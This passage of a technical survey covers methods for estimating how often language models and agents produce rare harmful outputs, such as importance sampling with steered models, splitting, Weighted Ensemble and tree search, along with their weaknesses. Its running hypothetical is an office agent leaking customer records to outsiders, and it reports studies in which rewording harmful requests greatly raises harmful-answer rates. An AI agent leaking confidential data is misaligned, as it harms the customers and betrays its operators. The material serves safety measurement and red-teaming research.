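Wu and Hilton started this line of work for language models by estimating how often a small transformer would choose a particular token when its input was a string of randomly drawn tokens. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

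The proposal in these experiments changes the inputs, not the model. One version adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that push the model towards the target. Another takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

Wu and Hilton compared these with activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and estimates the target's probability from the distribution's tail. It doesn't search for inputs that trigger the target. The better of two versions splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

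Both versions of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation on average, and the simpler kind of extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The position-by-position version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens.

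However, the scoring made methods that failed completely look better than they were. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the score could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody has those probabilities in practice. It finds that importance sampling over inputs often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and that the best method depends on how harmful underestimates are. When they are very harmful, the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods can be the best choice because it tends to overestimate.

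Extrapolation is also worth working on because, in principle, a search can fail to find an output whose probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Searching for an input that produces one particular code would fail, but treating the codes as random gives an easy estimate of its probability. A search would fail in much the same way on a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes some progress on estimation with a method that needs no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling. But the method applies to simple networks with random weights, before any training, which are very different from an office agent.

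### Harmful answers from five models

Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to complete answers to fixed prompts. Their 313 requests come from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and contain no tricks to get around the model's training. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. Before estimating anything, they drew 10,000 answers per request from each of their five small models:

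| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the number of draws and on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear in that column even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than this, since a constant false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced a higher figure. But the rate could well differ between models. Importance sampling does not remove the problem, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer, whether or not the answer is harmful.

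To make the estimates, Angell and colleagues used a version of each model that they had steered towards harmful answers. Stronger steering produced more harm but moved the altered model further from the original, so they tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one they estimated was closest to the ideal proposal. That setting gave the lowest error for all the models they considered.

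The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With direct sampling, 500 samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such harm. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested on two of the models with 20 innocent but leading questions for each behaviour. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

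The evidence is weakest for rare harms, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct draws, so a measured probability of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single harmful answer. The exact 95% interval for one harm in 10,000 runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with that figure is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. They also excluded from the comparison every request whose direct draws contained no harm.

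The same doubt applies to part of their finding that rewording a request can shift the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the worst rewording. No feasible number of direct draws could confirm 5 in a trillion, and the estimate may have missed the ways Phi-4 would naturally give a harmful answer.

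The upper end of these shifts is much better supported, because Angell and colleagues confirmed it by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of requests with any harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. They also use the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen requests, a kind of extrapolation that a later section covers.

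Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could verify, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. To find the true probability, they sampled ordinary runs and added up the probability the model assigned to the target token at each position until the token appeared. The average of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, and every run contributes to it, even if the token never appears. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method of sampling from a proposal model needed on average more than 800 times less computing than direct sampling, including the computing used to train the proposal model.

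The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, with 128 samples per estimate. The longest outputs were 50 tokens, about two sentences.

### What length does to the weights

The weight of a whole output is the product of the ratios at each token. If the altered model makes a typical token of the original's output 5% less likely, the weight grows by about 5% at each token, and after 200 tokens it is about 20,000. The logarithm of the weight is a sum, which is easier to work with. Averaging that logarithm over trajectories from the original model gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

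$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\right]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_Q$ are the two models' distributions over the next token, given the prefix $h_t$. The divergence is in nats if the logarithms are natural. The second equality means that the divergence over a whole output is the sum of the average divergences at each token.

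Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of a divergence. For a rare harm, the original distribution in that divergence has to be restricted to harmful trajectories:

$$D_H=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{P(\tau\mid H)}{Q(\tau)}\;\middle|\;H\right]=\ln\frac{1}{R}-\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\;\middle|\;H\right].$$

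About $e^{D_H+s}$ samples are enough and $e^{D_H-s}$ are too few, provided $s$ is large compared with the typical variation in the log weight. The rule is therefore precise only if the log weight stays fairly close to its average.

In direct sampling, $Q=P$, so the last term is zero and $e^{D_H}$ is $1/R$, which is 1,000 for the office agent. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that an altered model has a clear advantage over direct sampling if its divergence is far below $\ln(1/R)$, which is 6.9 nats for the agent.

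Suppose that a leak depends on one decisive token, which the original model produces 1 time in 1,000 and the altered model almost always. This gains 6.9 nats, which cancels the first term. But suppose the steering also disturbs every other token slightly, adding 0.05 nats of divergence each. After 200 tokens the divergence is 10 nats, so the tester needs roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, samples, which is more than direct sampling would have needed. After 1,000 tokens it is 50 nats, which requires about $5\times10^{21}$ samples, or more than 160,000 years of sampling at a billion samples a second.

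Even 22,000 samples is optimistic. If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with a mean of 10 nats, its standard deviation must be about 4.5 nats for the weights to average out correctly. An estimate from 22,000 samples would then typically be well under half the true rate. Beh and colleagues show that an accurate estimate requires exactly this condition: the sample size must be far larger than the typical weight of the original model's harmful trajectories divided by $R$.

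The office agent's runs are much longer than this example. If each of its 100 tool calls is 100 tokens long, a task is 10,000 tokens, or 500 nats at the same rate. Written reasoning adds more tokens. Angell and colleagues point out that the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even when the judge reads only the answer.

Length causes the same problem in other fields. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Importance sampling for metastable and multiscale dynamical systems*, studies random systems that stay near a resting point for a long time before suddenly escaping. One standard proposal is almost optimal in theory as the noise becomes very small, but at realistic noise levels its weights get worse exponentially with the length of the simulation. The problem comes from trajectories that stay near the resting point for most of the simulation and escape near the end, much like a long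 agent task that is uneventful until a leak at the end.

This method can still work in principle for long runs and rare harms, because the ideal proposal has a divergence of zero at any length. At each token, the ideal proposal changes the model's probabilities only as much as that token changes the chance of eventual harm, which for most tokens is hardly at all. In a textbook problem with normal distributions, Beh and colleagues find a proposal whose divergence settles at about 0.4 nats as the event becomes rarer. But if the proposal points persistently in even a slightly wrong direction, the divergence grows without limit. They also conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough samples for both to work.

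### Keeping the altered model close

Angell and colleagues limit the divergence in two ways. One is to let the altered model write only the opening of the answer and then switch to the original. All later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1, so in the example a switch after 20 tokens would hold the divergence to about 1 nat, provided the decisive token is among those 20. This suits harmful requests, because the first few words often determine whether the model refuses. It helps little when an agent decides to leak at its 60th tool call. A tester could instead alter only the calls that send something outside the company, but none of these studies tried that.

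They also mix the two models at every token, sampling from the original with probability $\alpha$ and from the altered model otherwise. If the steering shifts most tokens only slightly, an equal mixture cuts the divergence from those tokens to about a quarter. In the 200-token example that leaves 2.5 nats, plus 0.7 nats because the mixture samples the decisive token only about half the time. The exponential falls from 22,000 to about 25. At 1,000 tokens it is still around 540,000, so the problem returns in longer generations. Mixing also helps less when a harm depends on many small shifts, since it weakens all of them.

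Another remedy is resampling, which copies promising partial trajectories and drops others. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does this using only the original model. The next section covers such methods.

### Several turns and a simulated world

A run with tools or users also contains text that the model did not write. Suppose the altered agent works in the same environment as the real one. Writing out both probabilities with the formula for a whole trajectory gives

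$$w(\tau)=\frac{P(o_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{P(o_1)\prod_t \pi_Q(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_Q(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the estimate doesn't require the probability that a supplier will send one particular reply, which nobody can calculate. Angell and colleagues propose an untested formula of the same form for conversations, where the first message is drawn from real data and a simulated user writes the rest of the user's messages.

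The terms cancel only if both models face the same environment, meaning that the same prefix and action have the same chance of leading to each possible reply. Suppose that, to see more leaks, the tester gives the altered agent a simulated mailbox where threads mixing colleagues and outsiders appear in 1 task in 10 instead of the true 1 in 100. If all leaks happen in those tasks, the formula will overstate the leak rate tenfold unless the tester also multiplies by 1/10, the ratio of the true frequency to the simulated one. The tester can easily make this correction for a frequency they set themselves, but usually can't correct for an unmeasured difference between two simulators.

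When the program around the model replaces a long history with a model-written summary, the weight must also account for which model wrote it. If the altered model writes the summary, the weight includes the probabilities of its tokens under both models. If the original model always writes it, those probabilities cancel.

Even with a correct weight, the method estimates the leak rate only in the simulated world. A steered agent may also take conversations in unusual directions, where a simulated user is probably least realistic. The tester needs both models' probabilities for every token. Angell and colleagues' kind of steering also requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents access to a model through an online service generally could not use it.

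### When the heaviest samples are missing

Suppose the office agent leaks customer records in two ways. In half of the cases it attaches them to an outside email, and in the other half it shares a folder that happens to contain them. The altered agent is 500 times as likely to leak records by attachment, but only one hundredth as likely to leak them by sharing a folder, because it seldom uses folders.

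In 1,000 runs of the altered agent, about 250 leak by attachment, each with a weight of 1/500. The estimate is then 1 in 2,000, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of about 5%. The chance that those runs include a folder leak, which would reveal the mistake, is only 0.5%. If one does occur, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1 in 10. The method is unbiased, but nearly every individual estimate is too low. Although the altered agent leaks 250 times as often as the real one, the true variance of the estimate is about 50 times that of direct sampling with the same number of runs.

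Standard checks would not catch this. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen threshold by a sample size that depends only on the threshold, however badly the proposal fits. In one of their examples, they reweight fair coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stays fairly small, which gives a false impression of accuracy.

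They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, with 1% as a possible threshold. A large share is a clear warning, but they give a counterexample showing that a small one doesn't prove safety. In the office example, the largest share would be about 0.4%. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about effective sample size, another common check, which can look good even when the proposal misses whole groups of harmful trajectories.

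One protection is to choose one of the two models at random for each run and let it write the entire trajectory. If half the runs use the real agent, and each weight is calculated against the mixture, no weight can exceed 2. The estimate is then at worst about as precise as direct sampling with half as many runs. The tester still needs enough runs for the missed harm to appear. In the example, a folder leak has a 22% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs and a 92% chance in 10,000.

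Without such a mixture, the estimate gives only a lower limit on the true rate. The weights are never negative and the estimate is not too high on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 1 in 2,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that the agent leaks in at least 1 task in 40,000. No similar calculation gives an upper limit, because the samples contain no information about harms that the altered model almost never commits.

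## Spending more samples on trajectories heading towards harm

In splitting, the unaltered office agent takes every step, and the tester only decides which partial runs to continue. The tester copies a run that seems to be heading towards a leak, so that the agent can continue it in several ways, and may drop a run that seems harmless. Each run carries a weight that corrects for the copying and dropping. The methods described here have been tried on text, not on agents.

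### Four stages of one in ten

Suppose one kind of leak happens in four stages. The agent copies customer records into a working file, attaches the file to a draft email, adds an outside address, and sends the email. The agent has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each stage once it has completed the ones before, whatever else has happened, so 1 task in 10,000 ends in this kind of leak.

The tester starts 1,000 tasks, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses each run when the agent copies the records. About 100 runs get that far, and the other 900 finish without a leak. The tester makes ten copies of each paused run and divides its weight among them, so 1,000 partial runs continue with a weight of 1/10,000 each. The tester does the same after the second and third stages, so the last stage starts with 1,000 runs with a weight of 1/1,000,000 each. About 100 of them send the email, and their weights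 add up to 1/10,000.

The estimate is the product of the four fractions that passed. If $p_k$ is the chance of passing stage $k$ and $N$ runs attempt each stage, its relative error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}}=\sqrt{4\times\frac{0.9}{1{,}000\times 0.1}}\approx 0.19.$$

Sampling 4,000 runs directly would produce 0.4 leaks on average, and two times in three it would produce none. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 runs to match an error of 19%.

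This is the ideal case, because all runs that pass a stage have the same prospects. Suppose instead that only 1 in 100 of the runs that copy the records could go further. The 100 paused runs would include one such run on average, but could easily include none or two. The error would then be at least 100%, however carefully the tester handled the later stages.

### The ideal progress score

To choose which runs to copy, the tester needs a score for how far each has progressed towards harm. The ideal score is the prefix value, the probability that a trajectory with a given prefix will end up containing the harm event:

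$$v(h_t)=\Pr[H(\tau)=1\mid h_t].$$

In the example, the prefix value is 1 in 1,000 once the agent has copied the records, 1 in 100 once it has attached them, and 1 in 10 once it has added the outside address. Before anything has happened it equals the trajectory rate $R$, and at the end of the run it is 1 or 0. In between, it equals the average of what it will be one step later:

$$v(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[v(h_{t+1})\mid h_t\right].$$

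A run that looks less alarming can have a higher prefix value. In the Markov chain that Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted to agent runs, mild runs were more likely than critical ones to reach a violation within five steps, so a tester who copied the most severe-looking runs would have favoured those less likely to reach one.

Nobody can calculate the prefix value exactly for a real model. Yang and colleagues point out that the prefix value at the start is the probability the tester wants to know. Calculating it means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about $10^{47}$ different ten-token outputs. Training a model to predict the prefix value from ordinary runs is also hard, because a harm with a probability of 1 in a million produces about one positive example per million runs.

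Practical methods therefore use a substitute, which only has to separate runs that are more likely to reach the harm from runs that are less likely to, even if its values are inaccurate.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Physicists introduced Weighted Ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to one another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* adapts it to text. The program keeps $N$ partial answers to one prompt, each with a starting weight of $1/N$, and the original model extends them all to the next checkpoint. The program then sorts the partial answers into groups by some measure of progress and resamples each group to about the same size. It draws from the group's members with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies. It repeats these steps until the answers are complete,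 then estimates the probability of harm as the total weight of the harmful answers.

Suppose that at some checkpoint there are 100 partial stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and that 96 are bland and 4 are menacing. After the redraw there are 50 of each. A bland story now weighs 0.0192 and a menacing one 0.0008. The menacing group gets 12.5 times as many continuations as before, but still has 4% of the total weight.

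The proof that this causes no bias is short. Multiply the weight of each partial answer by its prefix value, and add up the results:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,v(h_i).$$

At the start, every prefix is the same and $S=R$. Extending the answers leaves $S$ unchanged on average, because a prefix value is the average of its next values. So does the redraw. If a group has total weight $W$ and $n$ places, each place goes to member $i$ with probability $w_i/W$ and carries a weight of $W/n$, so the expected weight of that member's copies is

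$$n\times\frac{w_i}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w_i.$$

At the end, every prefix value is 1 or 0, and $S$ is the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average for any $N$ and any way of grouping, as long as the grouping uses only what has happened so far.

The grouping does affect precision. For large $N$, and apart from the stretch before the first checkpoint, each group adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,\sigma_b^2$$

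to the variance at each checkpoint. Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that an ordinary answer falls into group $b$, $\alpha_b$ is the group's share of the places, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance within the group of the prefix value at the next checkpoint. The variance is smallest when each group's share is proportional to $\pi_b\sigma_b$. An improbable group therefore deserves many places if its members could still go either way, and hardly any if their fate is settled. Giving every group the same number of places, as the paper does, is simpler but only roughly right.

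### A gain of two, at best

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, and a classifier that scored the stories' toxicity. In 1,048,576 direct samples from one prompt, about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room, the model wrote sufficiently toxic stories at a rate of 1.24 per 100,000. Each Weighted Ensemble estimate had a budget of 14,336 samples, with which direct sampling would find at least one such story only about one time in six. The gain in the table is the number of samples direct sampling needs divided by the number Weighted Ensemble needs for the same precision.

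| Grouping of the partial stories | Toxic share of final stories | Average estimate per 100,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 97.3% | 1.86 | 0.38 |
| By layer 3 activations at the latest token, then by toxicity | 54.0% | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| By layer 3 and final-layer activations at the latest token, then by toxicity | 53.8% | 1.25 | 2.02 |
| By layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then by toxicity | 76.7% | 1.29 | 2.16 |

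Random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient as direct sampling. It copied some stories and dropped others for no reason, which left fewer independent stories.

A high share of harmful samples does not show that an estimate is good. With grouping by toxicity, nearly all the final stories were toxic, yet the estimates were still less precise than those from direct sampling. It is seldom possible to predict from a story's opening words how it will end, so the program presumably made many copies of a few openings based on weak evidence.

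The better versions first grouped stories by the similarity of the model's internal activations, which can carry information about an ending the model has not yet written. At the eighth checkpoint, they switched to grouping stories by toxicity.

Even the best gain is small. The best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself, so a single run could be wrong by a large factor. A tester would also have to pick a layer without knowing which works best, and the three choices in the table range from no gain to a doubling. The average final-layer activation was comparatively reliable across prompts. The paper also reports how far each version's average was from the reference value, but that value is based on only 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of about 28%, so errors of 1% and 4% don't show that one version is more accurate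 than another.

The paper also tested harmful requests on two larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, three requests produced harmful answers at rates between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, which are not very rare. For the disinformation request (1 in 39), the estimates varied by about 20% of the true rate, about as much as direct sampling would with the same budget of 1,024 samples. For the illegal goods request (1 in 400), they varied less than half as much as direct sampling would. This is encouraging, but it comes from only five repetitions.

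More practically, the tester can change the definition of harm after sampling. In another story test, lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The versions that used activations still gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while two methods that had aimed their sampling at the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. A company that decides to count blocked leaks as well as completed ones could rescore its existing runs.

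### Training a model to see harm coming

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn the progress score instead of borrowing one. They train a "twist function" $\psi$ to approximate the prefix value, up to a constant factor. After each token $a$, which turns the prefix $h$ into $h'$, a partial answer gets the weight

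$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_Q(a\mid h)}\cdot\frac{\psi(h')}{\psi(h)},$$

and the program copies partial answers in proportion to these weights. The left-hand ratio is the ordinary importance weight for a token, and it equals 1 if the original model does the writing. The right-hand ratio measures how much the token has raised the apparent chance of harm. The average weight at each step, multiplied over all the steps, gives the estimate. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the twist function, so a bad twist costs precision but causes no bias.

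The program can also use the twist to guide the writing, by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by its twist. A perfect twist would give the ideal proposal for importance sampling. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo therefore combines splitting with an altered model.

Zhao and colleagues used their method to draw undesirable text from a pretrained model, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill in missing passages. Measuring a very rare harm is harder because the training needs examples of it, and Yang and colleagues note that getting them can itself be a rare-event problem.

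On the story about the cabinet, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an average estimate of 1.37 per 100,000, close to the reference, but the published spread of its estimates implies a gain of only about 0.5 relative to direct sampling. The gain for the steering method of Angell and colleagues is about 0.6. On the request about illegal goods, the twisted method returned zero in every repetition. These results come from the developers of Weighted Ensemble, who had less reason to tune the competing methods than their own. The steering method clearly beat direct sampling in its own developers' tests on other harms, so the ranking could easily change with the task.

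Yang and colleagues tested a variant that needs no training. They scored each prefix by sampling 20 two-token continuations and measuring how probable the target token became. On ten events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, this method was 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated copying had filled the population with descendants of a few high-scoring prefixes.

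Other applications of sequential Monte Carlo have the same weakness. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* uses it to solve mathematics problems and finds that severe collapse of this kind strongly predicts failure.

### Rewriting finished outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* takes a method from physics that works on complete outputs. It starts with a finished story, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. A rule that favours extreme scores then decides whether to keep the new version or return to the old one. After many such steps, stories appear with probability proportional to

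$$P(\tau)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(\tau)},$$

where $\phi$ is the score and $\lambda$ controls the direction and strength of the preference. The program increases the strength in ten stages. A statistical method called MBAR then combines the samples from all the stages with some ordinary ones, and works out how common each score is under the original model.

The test used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters, and 100-token continuations of one opening about a rhinoceros. The rare events were stories that a formula based on word and sentence length rated unusually hard or easy to read, and stories to which the model gave an unusually high or low probability. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the rewriting method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. But some of these estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled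 the number of steps. The paper concludes that they probably have the right order of magnitude.

The rewriting method also produces rare outputs that people can read. Some of the least readable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave such text a high probability even though no person would write it. The method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it through an online service that lets them have the model continue a given text.

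Its main limitation is that the score has to rise gradually on the way to the event. For a property that is nearly always absent, the paper recommends building a smoother substitute. Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 Small. The event was a target token appearing within ten tokens, and the substitute score was that token's probability. The method estimated 6.0 in 10,000 for a token whose true probability was 6.2 in 10,000, but its estimate was about a third too low for a token with a true probability of 1 in 87,000. It never produced the three rarer tokens, which had probabilities of 1 in 560,000 or lower, in 128,000 outputs for each. Yang and colleagues warn that such a search can pass the standard convergence check and still miss the event. They used the same settings for every token, so tuning might have helped.

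Splitting can also search over inputs or internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* starts with a population of activation vectors and raises a threshold on the score of one target token. At each level, it discards the vectors that score below the threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below it. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each level. RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues' method, applies the same idea to prompts, using increasingly severe events as the levels.

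Neither method follows a run as it unfolds. For the office agent, either one could search for the incoming emails most likely to cause a leak, but splitting within the run would still have to handle everything the agent does after reading them.

### Copying an agent halfway through a task

A program can copy a partial story by copying only its text, but copying the office agent at its 40th tool call also requires copying the mailbox, the files, the customer database and any running programs. Otherwise the copies interfere with one another. For example, if ten copies share one mailbox and one sends a draft, the other nine may find it there and behave differently. Weights from runs that interfere with one another no longer give an unbiased estimate.

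Restoring a saved state also causes errors if it repairs something that was broken in the original run. Suppose a corrupted mailing list causes most leaks, and the program restores the office files from a backup with an intact list. Every copy would then be safer than the run it came from, and the estimate would be too low. Some parts of the world, such as a supplier's website, can't be saved at all. A simulator in which a language model writes the tool results is easier to save and restore because most of its state is text, but the estimate then applies to the simulated world.

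Random tool results cause no bias if each copy draws its own. They even help, because two copies of a run may get different replies from a supplier and then act differently. But if the program replays one recorded reply to all ten copies, they will stay more alike than they should, and the tester will learn less from them than from ten copies that each drew their own reply.

The progress score must reflect everything in the run so far that could still affect the outcome. If the agent recorded a supplier's address as a colleague's at call 12, a score based only on the last few messages at call 60 would miss the error and treat the run as an ordinary meeting request. A better score would track which confidential files the agent has opened, what it has copied, whom it believes to be a colleague and what is in its drafts. The history that the model receives may not be enough to calculate this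 score, because the program may have replaced the early part with a summary. If earlier tests have produced some leaks, the tester could also train a model to measure how closely a partial run resembles the runs that leaked, though this would favour familiar kinds of leak.

If the score makes the same mistakes as the judge, splitting will steer runs towards whatever the judge wrongly flags, such as emailing records to an outside auditor who is entitled to them. People should therefore read the flagged runs at the end, many of which will share most of their history.

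### When there is nothing to copy

Splitting does not help if a run's earlier steps do not indicate whether harm is coming. If the office agent's hazard is the same at every call, whatever it did before, two clean runs that have reached the same call have the same prefix value. Neither is more dangerous, so no score can be used to choose between them, and copying one and dropping the other only makes the final runs more alike.

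A leak that looks sudden from one tool call to the next may develop gradually within a call, for instance as the agent types a list of recipients. Checkpoints inside the call would then help. If the leak depends on a single token that the tester can name in advance, it is simpler to add up that token's probability over ordinary runs, as Yang and colleagues did for their reference values.

Splitting also fails when harm depends on one rare choice at the beginning. Suppose the agent records a wrong address during its first call in 1 task out of 10,000, and then almost always leaks. If a tester starts 1,000 tasks and places the first checkpoint after that call, there is about a 90% chance that no run contains the mistake, and the estimate will be close to zero. If one run does contain it, the estimate will be about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The estimates average out to the true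 probability, but no single estimate is close to it. The tester could add checkpoints within the first call, or use an altered model for that call alone and correct for it with importance weights. Both remedies require the tester to have some idea of where the danger lies.

A score that recognises only one route to harm distorts the estimate less than an altered model that takes only one route. Take the agent that leaks records in 1 task in 1,000, half the time by attaching them to an email and half the time by sharing a folder. Suppose the score notices only attachments, 1% of runs are preparing one at the last checkpoint, and the program gives those runs half of its 1,000 places. There is a 78% chance that none of the other 500 runs shares a folder, which leaves the estimate at about half the true rate. If one does, it adds only its weight of about 1 in 500 to the estimate, whereas a single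 folder leak raised the estimate to 1 in 10 with the altered agent. When the $N$ places are divided equally among $B$ groups, no run can weigh more than $B/N$.

A result of zero is still hard to interpret, because the rule of three does not apply to 1,000 final runs that descend from a handful of early ones. The tester can record how many starting runs have surviving descendants, and repeat the whole procedure from scratch to see how much the estimates vary. In the wrong-address example, 20 repetitions would start 20,000 tasks and have an 86% chance of including the mistake at least once, the same chance as directly sampling 20,000 runs.

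## Searching the most likely trajectories instead of sampling

Sampling finds a harm only if one of the sampled outputs contains it. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can instead search its possible outputs systematically. These outputs form a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the search finds a harmful output, the tester also learns the probability of that exact output.

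Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, argue that testers should measure agent safety this way. They object to evaluations that run an agent once per task at temperature 0, or a few times with random sampling, because those runs show only what the agent happened to do. Safety training makes harmful behaviour unlikely but not impossible, so a few runs tend to miss it. A search can follow unlikely branches on purpose. Any harmful trajectory it finds is a witness, a concrete example that others can read and check.

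A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about an earlier version of the method for single responses. Even with only ten tokens to choose from at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible 20-token answers, so the search usually has to stop with most of the tree unexplored.

### How BOA explores an agent's runs

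The 2026 version of the program, BOA, handles agents. Its tree alternates between the model's outputs and the results of tool calls. Within a turn, BOA extends outputs in chunks of four tokens, since judging after every token would use up the available time before the agent completed a single tool call. It samples up to ten alternative chunks at each point. Early in a turn it tries many openings, and later it favours branches that the judge rates as dangerous. To score an unfinished branch, it samples five 100-token continuations from the model and averages the judge's verdicts on them. When a branch contains a complete tool call, BOA runs the tool and continues the tree from the result.

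BOA also drops branches that have become too unlikely. A fixed cutoff would not work, because every long trajectory is extremely improbable. The cutoff therefore depends on length. Let $L_n$ be the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a run:

$$L_n=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\Pr(\text{first } n \text{ tokens of } \tau)\right].$$

The tester chooses a small fraction $\beta$, and BOA drops any branch of $n$ tokens whose probability is below $\beta L_n$. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of trajectories within this budget, the safety score is

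$$S=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{B}}P(\tau)\,(1-H(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{B}}P(\tau)},$$

where $P(\tau)$ counts only the tokens that the model wrote. A score of 1 means that every trajectory within the budget is safe.

Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 tasks from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds per task. (Their selection rule, six tasks from each of eight risk categories, would give only 48.) They used four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest mean scores, 0.53 and 0.52. These averages do not estimate how often the agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included tasks that some or all of the models had failed at temperature 0.

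Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88 on tasks that all four models had handled safely at temperature 0, so the search found unsafe trajectories that the usual test had missed. On tasks where the models had disagreed, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.18.

The search took between two and six minutes per task on average. Llama-3.1-8B used 92,900 tokens per task because it kept making invalid tool calls and retrying them, while Llama-3.1-70B used 1,100. A single turn often takes hundreds of tokens, so Llama-3.1-70B's scores must be based on few complete trajectories.

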